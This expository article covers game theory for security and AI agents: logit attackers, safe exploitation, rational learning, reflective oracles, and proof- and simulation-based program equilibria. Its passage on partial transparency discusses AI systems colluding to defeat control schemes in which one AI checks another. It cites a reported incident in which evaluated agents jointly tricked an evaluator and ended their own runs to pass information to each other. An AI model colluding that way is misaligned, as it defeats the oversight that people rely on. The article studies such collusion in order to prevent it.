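At a checking rate of exactly 0.2, complying and violating give the party the same payoff, so a logit party splits evenly between them whatever its precision. The 50% violation rate in the first row of the table therefore doesn't depend on setting the precision to 0.5. The standard solution assumes the party complies, which gives the inspector −0.4. Against a logit party, the inspector's expected payoff is −8.4, the average of −0.4 for compliance and −16.4 for violation.

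Rahman and colleagues prove that this happens generally. As a logit follower becomes more precise, the payoff to a leader playing the strong Stackelberg strategy approaches the average over the follower's tied moves, not the best of them. The standard solution is usually defended on the grounds that the leader can break the tie with a tiny adjustment, but a less precise logit follower requires a larger one. To bring violations down to 0.7% in the inspection game, the inspector has to raise the rate by 0.1/λ, which is 0.01 at a precision of 10 but 0.2 at 0.5.

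Such ties are common in security games. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, explain that if the attacker had a single favourite target, the defender could move guards there from overprotected targets. A good defence therefore tends to leave several targets equally attractive, and a slight error about the attacker's payoffs can then change which one the attacker picks.

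Rahman and colleagues simulated a defender placing decoys on a computer network to measure how much the defender loses by assuming equilibrium. The network had 16 machines with real software flaws, and the defender's payoffs came from published severity scores. The Stackelberg strategy left five machines exactly tied as the attacker's best target. Its predicted loss was 76.92, but it lost about 77.4 against logit attackers. A defence designed for a logit attacker did better than the Stackelberg strategy at every combination of assumed and true precision, even when the assumed precision was wrong by a factor of 100.

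The advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than 1% of the loss. It was much larger under an older version of the severity scores, which produced a tie among nine machines with very different consequences for the defender. In that case, the Stackelberg strategy lost roughly 17 points more than predicted. The gains of 46% to 175% reported in the abstract come from separate runs with rescaled payoffs and are hard to reconcile with the main result.

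The same logit defence, with its precision fixed at 2, also beat the Stackelberg strategy against most simulated attackers who followed other rules, such as accepting any target close enough to the best. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against attackers who usually or always picked one best target. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers act once and never learn.

### Opponents who know about the model

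An opponent who does learn can exploit the model. Suppose the inspector estimates the violation rate from the party's record, starting as if it had already seen one violation and one period of compliance, and checks whenever the estimate is at least 10%. Banks and colleagues suggest this kind of estimate for a defender who takes the opponent to be non-strategic. A party that knows this rule complies for nine periods. The estimate falls to 1/11, the inspector stops checking, and the party violates. The estimate then rises to 2/12 and the inspector starts checking again, so the party complies for another nine periods before violating again.

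The inspector loses 38 in every ten periods, or 3.8 per period, compared with 2 in equilibrium. The party gains 1 per period instead of 0. The estimate soon becomes quite accurate, since the party violates one time in ten, but the inspector cannot use it to predict when the party will violate.

*The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) traces this objection to the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, who called it the get-taught-and-exploited problem. It also cites a more general result about no-regret learners, whose long-run average payoff is at least as good as that of the best single move in hindsight. Under mild assumptions, a player facing such a learner can get at least what it would get as a Stackelberg leader. A regulated party that could commit to violating just under one time in ten would keep the inspector from inspecting and gain about 1 per period,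 as in the example. An inspector who adapts to the record can therefore give the other side the advantage of commitment.

Playing the equilibrium forever avoids this but gives up easy gains. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy wins nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock, even though playing paper would win every time. Researchers on safe exploitation look for strategies in between, mostly in zero-sum games. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, define a strategy's exploitability as how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can win against it. A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε.

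In the airport game, the value is a loss of 3, which the defender secures by guarding the large terminal three quarters of the time. Suppose the record suggests that the attacker always strikes the small terminal. If the defender always guards that terminal, it loses nothing when the attacker strikes there and 12 when the attacker switches. If it guards the large terminal two thirds of the time, it loses 2.67 when the attacker strikes the small terminal and at most 4 otherwise, so this strategy is 1-safe.

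In a restricted Nash response, the defender assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p*, which represents the defender's confidence in the model, and otherwise plays a best response, knowing that the defender has a model. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that this amounts to choosing the best response to the model among all ε-safe strategies, for some ε. In the airport game, the defender keeps to the equilibrium when *p* is below 3/4, but abruptly switches to leaving the large terminal unguarded when *p* is above 3/4. A defender who is 80% sure of the model therefore risks losing 12, and the attacker may have planted the evidence that produced that confidence.

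Ganzfried and Sandholm base the risk on what the opponent has already given away. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), their algorithms rely on these gifts and never put the value of the game at risk in expectation. If an attacker at the airport strikes the unguarded car park, the defender loses 2 instead of 3, a gift of 1. The next day it can guard the large terminal two thirds of the time and lose at most 4 on average, which keeps the two-day total within the 6 it would expect to lose in equilibrium. An attacker who always strikes the small terminal is just as predictable but gives nothing away, because the equilibrium strategy loses 3 there too.

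More recent methods try to improve on earlier ones. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines minimax play with a learning rule to exploit weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk". *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates the worst-case loss from each proposed exploit before using it. This calculation is possible only in games small enough for a computer to solve.

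These methods are less useful for inspections, which are not zero-sum. The inspector's only safe strategy is to check every time, and it then loses exactly 2 whatever the party does. The party's choices therefore never leave the inspector with a surplus to risk, so an inspector that insisted on strict safety would never skip a check.

Robust optimisation is more promising here because it works with an announced rate. The defender chooses the strategy with the best worst case over a range of possible opponents. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) lists versions that allow for errors in the follower's payoffs and for followers whose responses are only approximately best. Suppose the inspector allows for a party that may choose any move whose payoff is within 5 of its best. Complying must then beat violating by at least 5, so 50*q* − 10 ≥ 5 and *q* = 0.3, plus a small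 margin to break the tie. The inspector loses about 0.6 if the party stays within that limit. The same rate deters any party that always plays its best response and gains less than about 17 from an unchecked violation, even if it has pretended for years to gain only 10.

Since the inspector fixes this rate without consulting the party's record, the party cannot influence it through its behaviour. But someone still has to choose the limit of 5. The logit party in the table sometimes makes larger mistakes, and would violate 7.6% of the time. With several defenders, such as neighbouring countries facing the same smugglers, the worst case for one may be a good outcome for another. Mutzari and colleagues therefore assume only that the attacker rarely picks a target clearly worse than the best one, and that small changes in payoffs cause small changes in behaviour. They prove that the defenders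 then have an approximate equilibrium that still holds if they are slightly wrong about the attacker's payoffs.

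## Whether rational players can learn to predict each other

A firm that knows an inspector is forecasting its behaviour will try to predict the forecast, the inspector will try to anticipate that prediction, and so on without end. Level-k reasoning stops this regress after a few steps, and Nash equilibrium avoids it by assuming that everyone's expectations are already correct. Neither explains how the players could form correct expectations. They might learn to predict each other from experience if they meet year after year.

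The difficulty is easiest to see in matching pennies, a game where two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the sides match, the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time and wins half the time.

Suppose the two players play many rounds and the mismatcher alternates between heads and tails. Once the matcher spots this, it wins every round. The mismatcher then has good reason to change the pattern, and when it does, the matcher's forecasts fail. A player has the same reason to abandon any pattern, however complicated, that lets the opponent predict its moves better than chance. The players cannot both predict perfectly, because they would then both win every round. The inspection game has the same problem, because its best responses also form a cycle.

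### When beliefs contain a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which rational players can learn to predict each other from experience. The players repeat the same game forever and see each other's past moves. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the others' strategies. Each player updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that made the observed moves more likely, and plays a best response to the updated beliefs. A strategy covers the whole repeated game, so an opponent who learns and adapts is still following a single strategy.

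Kalai and Lehrer proved that rational players in a repeated game will eventually predict its future course accurately and play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means that each player gives positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually follows.

Even a tiny grain of truth helps. Suppose the opponent's strategy involves no randomness and the player initially gives it a probability of 1/1000. The player's initial beliefs must then give the opponent's actual sequence of moves a probability of at least 1/1000, however long the game runs, because the true strategy makes those moves certain. Each time the player gives the opponent's actual next move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves. Ten such rounds would bring it below 1/1000, so there can be at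 most nine. Once the player's forecasts are good, a best response to them is close to a best response to what the opponent actually does.

Finding beliefs that meet the condition for both players at once is much harder. Each player must give some probability to the other's actual strategy, which is itself a best response to the other's beliefs about that player. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player gets a higher payoff in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

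Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other's defection seems close enough and then defect forever, which is a strategy of the same kind. Both players' beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, since a player who calculates best responses usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

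The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

### Two impossibility results

The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that several reasonable requirements on such a class conflict. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list four:

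- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class contains one that doesn't, and that only makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- The class always contains a strategy that is nearly a best response.

The result applies to repeated games like matching pennies, in which no move is always at least as good as the others and a player does worse by being predictable. If the opponent knows the matcher's move in advance, the matcher never wins. A matcher who knows the probabilities of the opponent's moves can always win at least half the time by matching the more likely one.

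The proof builds an opponent out of the player's own strategy. Suppose the matcher follows a deterministic strategy from the class. Swapping heads and tails in it produces a strategy for the mismatcher, also in the class, that shows the opposite side in every round, so the matcher never wins. The matcher can't both learn to predict this opponent and play nearly a best response to its beliefs, because with accurate predictions it could win every round by playing differently. The third requirement extends the argument to strategies that randomise.

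Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, dropped the requirements on the class and assumed instead that the players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. They showed that in some games, perfectly rational players under this uncertainty cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

To see why, suppose chance adds a small amount to each payoff before the first round, drawn from a continuous range, and each player sees only its own payoffs. Matching on heads might be worth 1.02 to the matcher, and matching on tails 1. If the matcher cares only about the current round, it is indifferent when it expects heads with probability 1/2.02, or about 0.495. At 0.496 it always shows heads, and at 0.494 it always shows tails. A player's belief almost never equals the exact probability that makes it indifferent,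 so the players don't randomise. But if neither randomises and both predict well, each will choose the move that beats the other's, which is impossible because only one of them can win a round.

Foster and Young describe the result as a feedback loop in which a player tries to act on a prediction, the opponent changes its behaviour in response, and the prediction becomes wrong. For a positive fraction of the time, the probability a player assigns to some move differs substantially from the true probability.

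This seems to clash with Tsebelis's defence of mixed strategies, which relied on slight uncertainty about payoffs. In a single inspection, a firm's choice looks random to an inspector who doesn't know its exact payoffs, even if the firm never randomises. In Foster and Young's setting, the payoffs stay the same from round to round, so the opponent has time to learn how a player with those payoffs behaves.

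Both impossibility results are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem, which implies that if the players never learn to predict each other, at least one player's beliefs lacked the grain of truth. Von Neumann's guarantee also still holds, since a player who shows heads at random half the time wins half the time without predicting anything. The results weaken the case for using equilibrium to predict what experienced opponents will do.

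### An oracle that may toss a coin

Wyeth and colleagues note that it took 22 years to find a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses. The solution uses reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. Each question to a reflective oracle specifies a program, an input and a probability p. The oracle must answer yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 on that input is higher than p, and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. It also has some freedom with programs that may run forever without an output. The programs may toss coins and consult the oracle, even about their own behaviour.

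That last possibility leads to a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes at random half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the one case where the oracle is allowed to give either answer. In matching pennies, the same freedom allows two players who are predicting each other to end up randomising.

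The class consists of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including every strategy that an ordinary computer program could follow. A player who is unsure which strategy in the class the opponent is using can average the strategies' predictions, giving each some positive weight. Leike and colleagues showed that a program with the oracle can compute this average, so the forecast doesn't require a more powerful machine.

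The best response stays in the class as well. Suppose a player expects a payoff of 0.7 from heads and 0.4 from tails, on a scale from 0 to 1. It builds a small program that outputs 1 with probability

(0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65

and asks the oracle whether this program is more likely than not to output 1. The oracle must answer yes, and the player shows heads. If tails were better, the probability would be below one half and the answer would be no. If the two were equally good, the oracle could answer at random, but either move would then be a best response. The player can therefore find its best response with one question to the oracle, without having to calculate whether two payoffs are exactly equal. Unlike players in program equilibrium, it never sees the opponent's program.

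### What the oracle results proved

Leike and colleagues used this construction to obtain a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. They also proved that a computer can approximate a suitable oracle by producing a series of answers that approach the oracle's, although it cannot determine how close it has come at any point.

They then considered players who don't know what game they are in, and found that a grain of truth is no longer enough. In their example, the matcher plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but each started out almost certain that any change would lead to a payoff of 0 forever. Neither ever tries a change, so neither learns that this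 belief is wrong.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely each now seems, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player try actions that a cautious best response would rule out. If all players use Thompson sampling with the oracle, the probability that each is within any chosen small distance of a best response approaches 1.

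Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It suggested, but did not prove, that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game would converge. The later paper proves this and shows that the players needn't know that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing each side about half the time, which is surprising because a player with fixed beliefs never needs to randomise.

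Wyeth and colleagues also explain how their class avoids the two impossibility results. It does not meet Nachbar's third requirement, because it contains a randomising strategy that no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate in every round. Foster and Young's argument fails because the class is countable (its members can be put in a numbered list), which rules out changing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

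All the players have to consult the same oracle, however, which partly serves the same purpose as common knowledge in standard theory. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in the real world, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It suits adversaries much less well, because there are many reflective oracles, and a smuggler and a customs office have no obvious reason to rely on the same one.

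### AI agents that sample a belief and respond to it

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) claims that existing AI agents built on large language models can approach equilibrium in repeated games without special training. He argues that these agents don't reliably choose the move with the highest expected payoff, so he models each one as picking a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and planning a best response to it.

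Sampling lowers the agent's payoff compared with a best response to its full beliefs, but Kang proves that, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from those beliefs would differ. An agent that gives one hypothesis 90% and another 10% loses at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The loss shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of one hypothesis.

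The proof of convergence also assumes that each agent chooses from a finite list of hypotheses that includes the opponent's real strategy. This is the grain of truth that the oracle work was meant to construct. It is a demanding assumption when the opponent is another such agent, because the opponent's real strategy is then to sample hypotheses and respond to them, whereas the lists in Kang's experiments consisted of fixed rules. Play must also eventually reveal the opponent's strategy, or at least narrow the list to strategies that have the same consequences for the agent's payoffs, and the agent must carry out the plan it has selected.

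The theorem also excludes some adversarial games. It requires that at least one player can do as well by openly choosing a fixed move as by responding to the opponent's most damaging strategy. Matching pennies does not meet this condition, because a player who chooses openly wins 0, while one who responds to random play wins 1/2 on average. The inspection game just meets it, because the regulated party gets 0 by openly complying and also gets 0 by responding to the most damaging checking rate.

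In the experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a pricing game between two shops. Each game had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. Kang compared three procedures. In the first, the model chose a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then acted. In the third, it sampled a strategy for the opponent and then simulated the results of several replies. The table gives the range across the five games for rounds 190 to 200.

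| | Direct choice | Predict next move | Sample and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs known, any equilibrium move | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs known, named cooperative pattern | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Payoffs learned from noisy results, any equilibrium move | 69.1–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Payoffs learned from noisy results, named cooperative pattern | 0–10% | 0–15% | 72.7–79.1% |

The first row shows little advantage from planning, since direct choice failed in only one game, which involved a seller who could pass off poor goods. The large differences are in the rows for the named cooperative pattern, where the prompt described a particular cooperative strategy and told the agents to expect the opponent to follow it. Kang therefore treats success as evidence that agents can carry out such a pattern once they hold favourable beliefs. The planning also depended on a procedure built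 around the model, though the model itself had no extra training. Each agent faced a copy of itself, so the experiments did not test play against an opponent whose strategy isn't on the list.

### What convergence leaves open

Even when the conditions for convergence hold, they may be of little use against a patient adversary. In the earlier calculation, a player could make at most nine bad forecasts, but those nine could come at any time. A firm could comply for a thousand rounds before its first violation, and the inspector's forecasts would look excellent until then.

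Leike and colleagues point out that players also don't generally learn what would happen in situations they never reach. An inspector who checks every time may predict the firm's behaviour perfectly and still not know what it would do unwatched.

Convergence also doesn't ensure a good outcome. In Kang's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator loses 5. If both always defect, neither can gain by changing, since a player who cooperated alone would lose 5. Always defecting is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game.

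Mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium. Suppose there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, so the players can expect four rounds in all, and each player will defect forever once the other has defected. Continuing to cooperate earns 12 on average, while defecting at once earns 5 and then nothing. The convergence theorems allow either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Kang's broader measure counted both as successes, so a pair of agents that defected in every round from 190 to 200 scored 100%.

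## Players who can read or simulate each other's programs

The players discussed so far have had to infer each other's strategies from payoffs, reasoning or past behaviour. Some players can read each other's strategies directly, as when one company reads another's published bylaws, or one piece of software reads another's source code before dealing with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, argue that game theory "remains ill-equipped" to study such players, because even a single encounter between two fully visible programs can have an outcome that experts don't expect. It makes little sense to assume that programmers have chosen best responses to each other if they can't foresee the outcome.

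### Choosing a program instead of a move

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the text of the other programs and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so no player can gain by submitting a different one.

Players who can read each other's programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If the players choose moves directly, both defect and get 1. Now suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets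 at most 1. The two identical programs therefore form an equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to papers from the 1980s.

Tennenholtz generalised it in a folk theorem, a result that describes every payoff the players could get in some equilibrium. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it, payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium if and only if they are feasible and give each player at least its minimax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if some set of independently chosen mixed strategies produces them. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest to which the others can hold it. To reach these payoffs, the players submit programs that carry out the agreed strategies if everyone has submitted the agreed program. If one player has submitted something else,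 the other programs hold that player to its minimax payoff.

In the inspection game, the regulated party's minimax payoff is 0 and the inspector's is −2. The party can therefore submit a program that always complies, and the inspector can submit one that reads the party's program and never checks. Both get 0, whereas an inspector who commits to a checking rate loses 0.4. This arrangement works only if the program the inspector reads is the one that will run.

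The theorem also allows very unequal results. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. The first player's program could always cooperate while the second's cooperates only half the time, which gives the first player 1.5 and the second 3.5. The first player would still do worse by submitting a different program, since it would then get at most 1. The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach.

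Programs that compare texts are also fragile. If two programmers write the same rule but one adds a comment or renames a variable, the programs no longer match and both defect. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, however it is written.

### Programs that search for proofs

Critch and his co-authors study two programs that try to prove what their opponents will do. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") searches every possible proof of up to *k* characters for one showing that the opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

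CUPOD's choice can depend on *k*, the limit on proof length. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of that fact is so short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

If the proof system proves only true statements, CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, and DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. CUPOD therefore looks friendlier, and one might expect two copies of it to cooperate. Two copies of DUPOC seem bound to defect, because to prove that its copy will cooperate, DUPOC would apparently have to prove that the copy will find a proof that DUPOC will find a proof, and so on without end.

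Critch and colleagues put the question about DUPOC to roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, some 95% expected the search to fail and the program to defect. In fact, when *k* is large enough, two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to proof systems that can express statements about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. The theorem states that, for any statement P, if such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.

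For DUPOC, let P be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with its copy".

1. If P has a proof of at most *k* characters, DUPOC will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
2. Step 1 follows directly from DUPOC's code, so the proof system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Critch had earlier proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. It guarantees that, once *k* is large enough, P has a proof that fits within the limit.
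5. Both copies find that proof, and both cooperate.

For CUPOD, let P be the statement "CUPOD defects against its copy". A proof of P would make CUPOD defect, so the same five steps show that both copies defect.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then P is true", which logicians can construct even though it refers to itself. Suppose S has a proof. Then the system can also prove that S has a proof, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of P. The theorem assumes that if P has a proof, then P is true, so P is true. This argument shows that if S has a proof, P is true, which is what S states. So S has a proof, and P follows. The self-reference in S replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs.

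DUPOC cooperates with a broad class of programs, not only copies of itself, as long as it can verify within its limit that they will cooperate. If a program would have cooperated but its code is too convoluted to analyse, DUPOC defects against it. This gives programmers a reason to write programs that are easy to check.

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions may behave in similar ways. Two companies may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to be sure of being cheated. If they then open their records to each other, their expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling, as it does with CUPOD. Critch and colleagues advise institutions about to reveal their inner workings to adopt a DUPOC-like policy first, so that they cooperate once they know that the other side will. They also draft a joint declaration meant to lead two such institutions to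 cooperate without an enforceable contract. The theorems do not establish that this would work, because they concern agents that can represent their own reasoning formally, and few institutions do. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem has a simpler proof, which would bring the mathematics closer to the declaration.

### How hard the outcomes are to work out

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a particular proof system, designed so that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in DUPOC's code produces CUPOD, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a program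 that defects against it, so DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

The same preprint corrects an example in the earlier paper. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues called its behaviour towards an unconditional cooperator an easy exercise and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every opponent. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the implication it looks for, and it would defect. Löb's theorem says that if we can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then we can prove the statement itself, so DIMCID does defect. A computer checked this proof and the others in the preprint.

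A defender of standard theory can fairly reply that a program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the moves are programs. But to fill in that game's payoffs, the analyst must know what each pair of programs will do. Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings among twelve short programs. They settled 69 and showed that the other nine depend on unsolved questions about the length of proofs. In those nine, one program may need to prove that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same length limit. This supports a narrower version of the complaint by Critch and colleagues, which is that the payoff table can be very hard to complete, even though the concept of equilibrium still applies.

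Proof search is also slow, because the time needed to check every possible string grows exponentially with the strings' length. Critch and colleagues answer that a program could try the most promising proofs first, and that two copies of DUPOC would stop almost at once if the right proof came first. Cooper and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

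### Programs that simulate each other

A program can predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code instead of using proofs. If both programs do this without a stopping rule, each simulation starts another and neither program ever chooses a move.

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot (2019) solves this with a little randomness. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against FairBot and copies the opponent's move. When two FairBots play each other, each simulation may start another, but each has a chance ε of ending the chain. At ε = 0.1, a chain contains nine simulations on average, and only about one in 200 goes beyond 50. The last simulated program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

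FairBot is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. The defector gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. If ε is at most 2/3, this is no more than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and two FairBots form an equilibrium.

Two programmers who choose different methods can still cooperate. Suppose one submits DUPOC and the other FairBot. If DUPOC can prove that FairBot will cooperate, DUPOC cooperates, and FairBot does too because it copies DUPOC's move. A proof that FairBot cooperates would therefore lead FairBot to cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies again. Oesterheld shows that four such programs all cooperate with one another if he slightly relaxes one of them to allow for FairBot's randomness. None of the four cooperates with the program that accepts only exact copies.

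With three players, each FairBot would have to simulate two others, which would each simulate two more. If ε is below one half, the simulations multiply faster than they stop, and there is a positive probability that they never end. At ε = 0.1, they end only about 11% of the time.

Each program could instead pick one opponent at random and simulate only that one. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a player can punish everyone by defecting. It fails if a player has to single out the culprit, because seeing an opponent defect in a simulation doesn't reveal whether that opponent defected unprovoked or was punishing the third player.

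Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation a program may use, and each program simulates the others only at lower levels, so the simulation must end. A program can also check several earlier levels, like rounds of a repeated game, to find who defected first. With this method, simulation can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff.

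Without the shared sequence, some of these equilibria disappear. In one example, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally. A pirate who alone tries to steal the treasure gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, so the other two can best punish a thief by both hiring one. But if the pirates use separate random numbers, they may not detect the theft at the same time, and one lawyer is not enough. A pirate who steals three quarters of the time can then expect at least 10.66, more than the 10 from an equal split. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can secure the equal split in this game without shared randomness, provided that the programs can't punish an opponent by running forever.

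Adversaries would therefore have to agree on a source of random numbers that none of them can manipulate, such as a public lottery draw. Rational learners similarly have to share a reflective oracle, which would be much harder to arrange.

### Partial transparency and collusion

Most players see only part of each other's decision procedures. A developer may let outsiders query an AI model without showing them its parameters, or two AI agents may know only that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, instead of the opponent's code.

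Information about an opponent's program can be provably worthless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Then, if nobody randomises between programs, the possible outcomes are the same as if neither program could see anything. For example, an opponent that has seen only a program's answers to certain test questions can't rule out different behaviour elsewhere.

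Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with collusion. Some proposals for controlling AI systems rely on one system to check or challenge another. If each would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation defeats the purpose of the check. The paper cites reports on the Hugging Face hacking incident of July 2026, in which AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. The incident is a reason to study collusion, but it doesn't show that the agents colluded because they could read one another's programs.

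They tested their model on a prisoner's dilemma with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. With full transparency, they started 1,000 simulated populations with random mixtures of the programs and let programs with above-average payoffs become more common. DUPOC survived in every population, and all of them ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium.

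They then varied how much the programs could learn about each other from similarities in either their behavior or their code. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program also had a level of caution, or how sure it had to be of facing a suitable partner before it cooperated. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

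| Certainty required before cooperating | Information from behaviour | Information from code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, the populations ended in defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they kept cycling with some cooperation. More cautious programs needed more information, and those that required certainty needed enough to identify the other program exactly.

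This suggests that limiting what AI agents can find out about each other could help prevent collusion. But the sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about unsolved questions of proof length, that programs can't find the disputed proofs within their limits. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but cooperation also appeared in some separate ranges of low transparency. The programs were also very simple and came from a short list known to both players. Duclaux and colleagues expect to see the same effect in leading language models, but they have not tested any.

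### Threats and commitment races

A player can also use a visible program to make a threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could publish a program that cooperates half the time if the other program always cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If the other player reads it before submitting a program, they get 1.5 by always cooperating and at most 1 by refusing. If they cooperate, the first player gets 3.5. This is the leader's advantage from ordinary commitment, except that the leader has also committed to punishing a refusal, even where doing so would lower the leader's own payoff.

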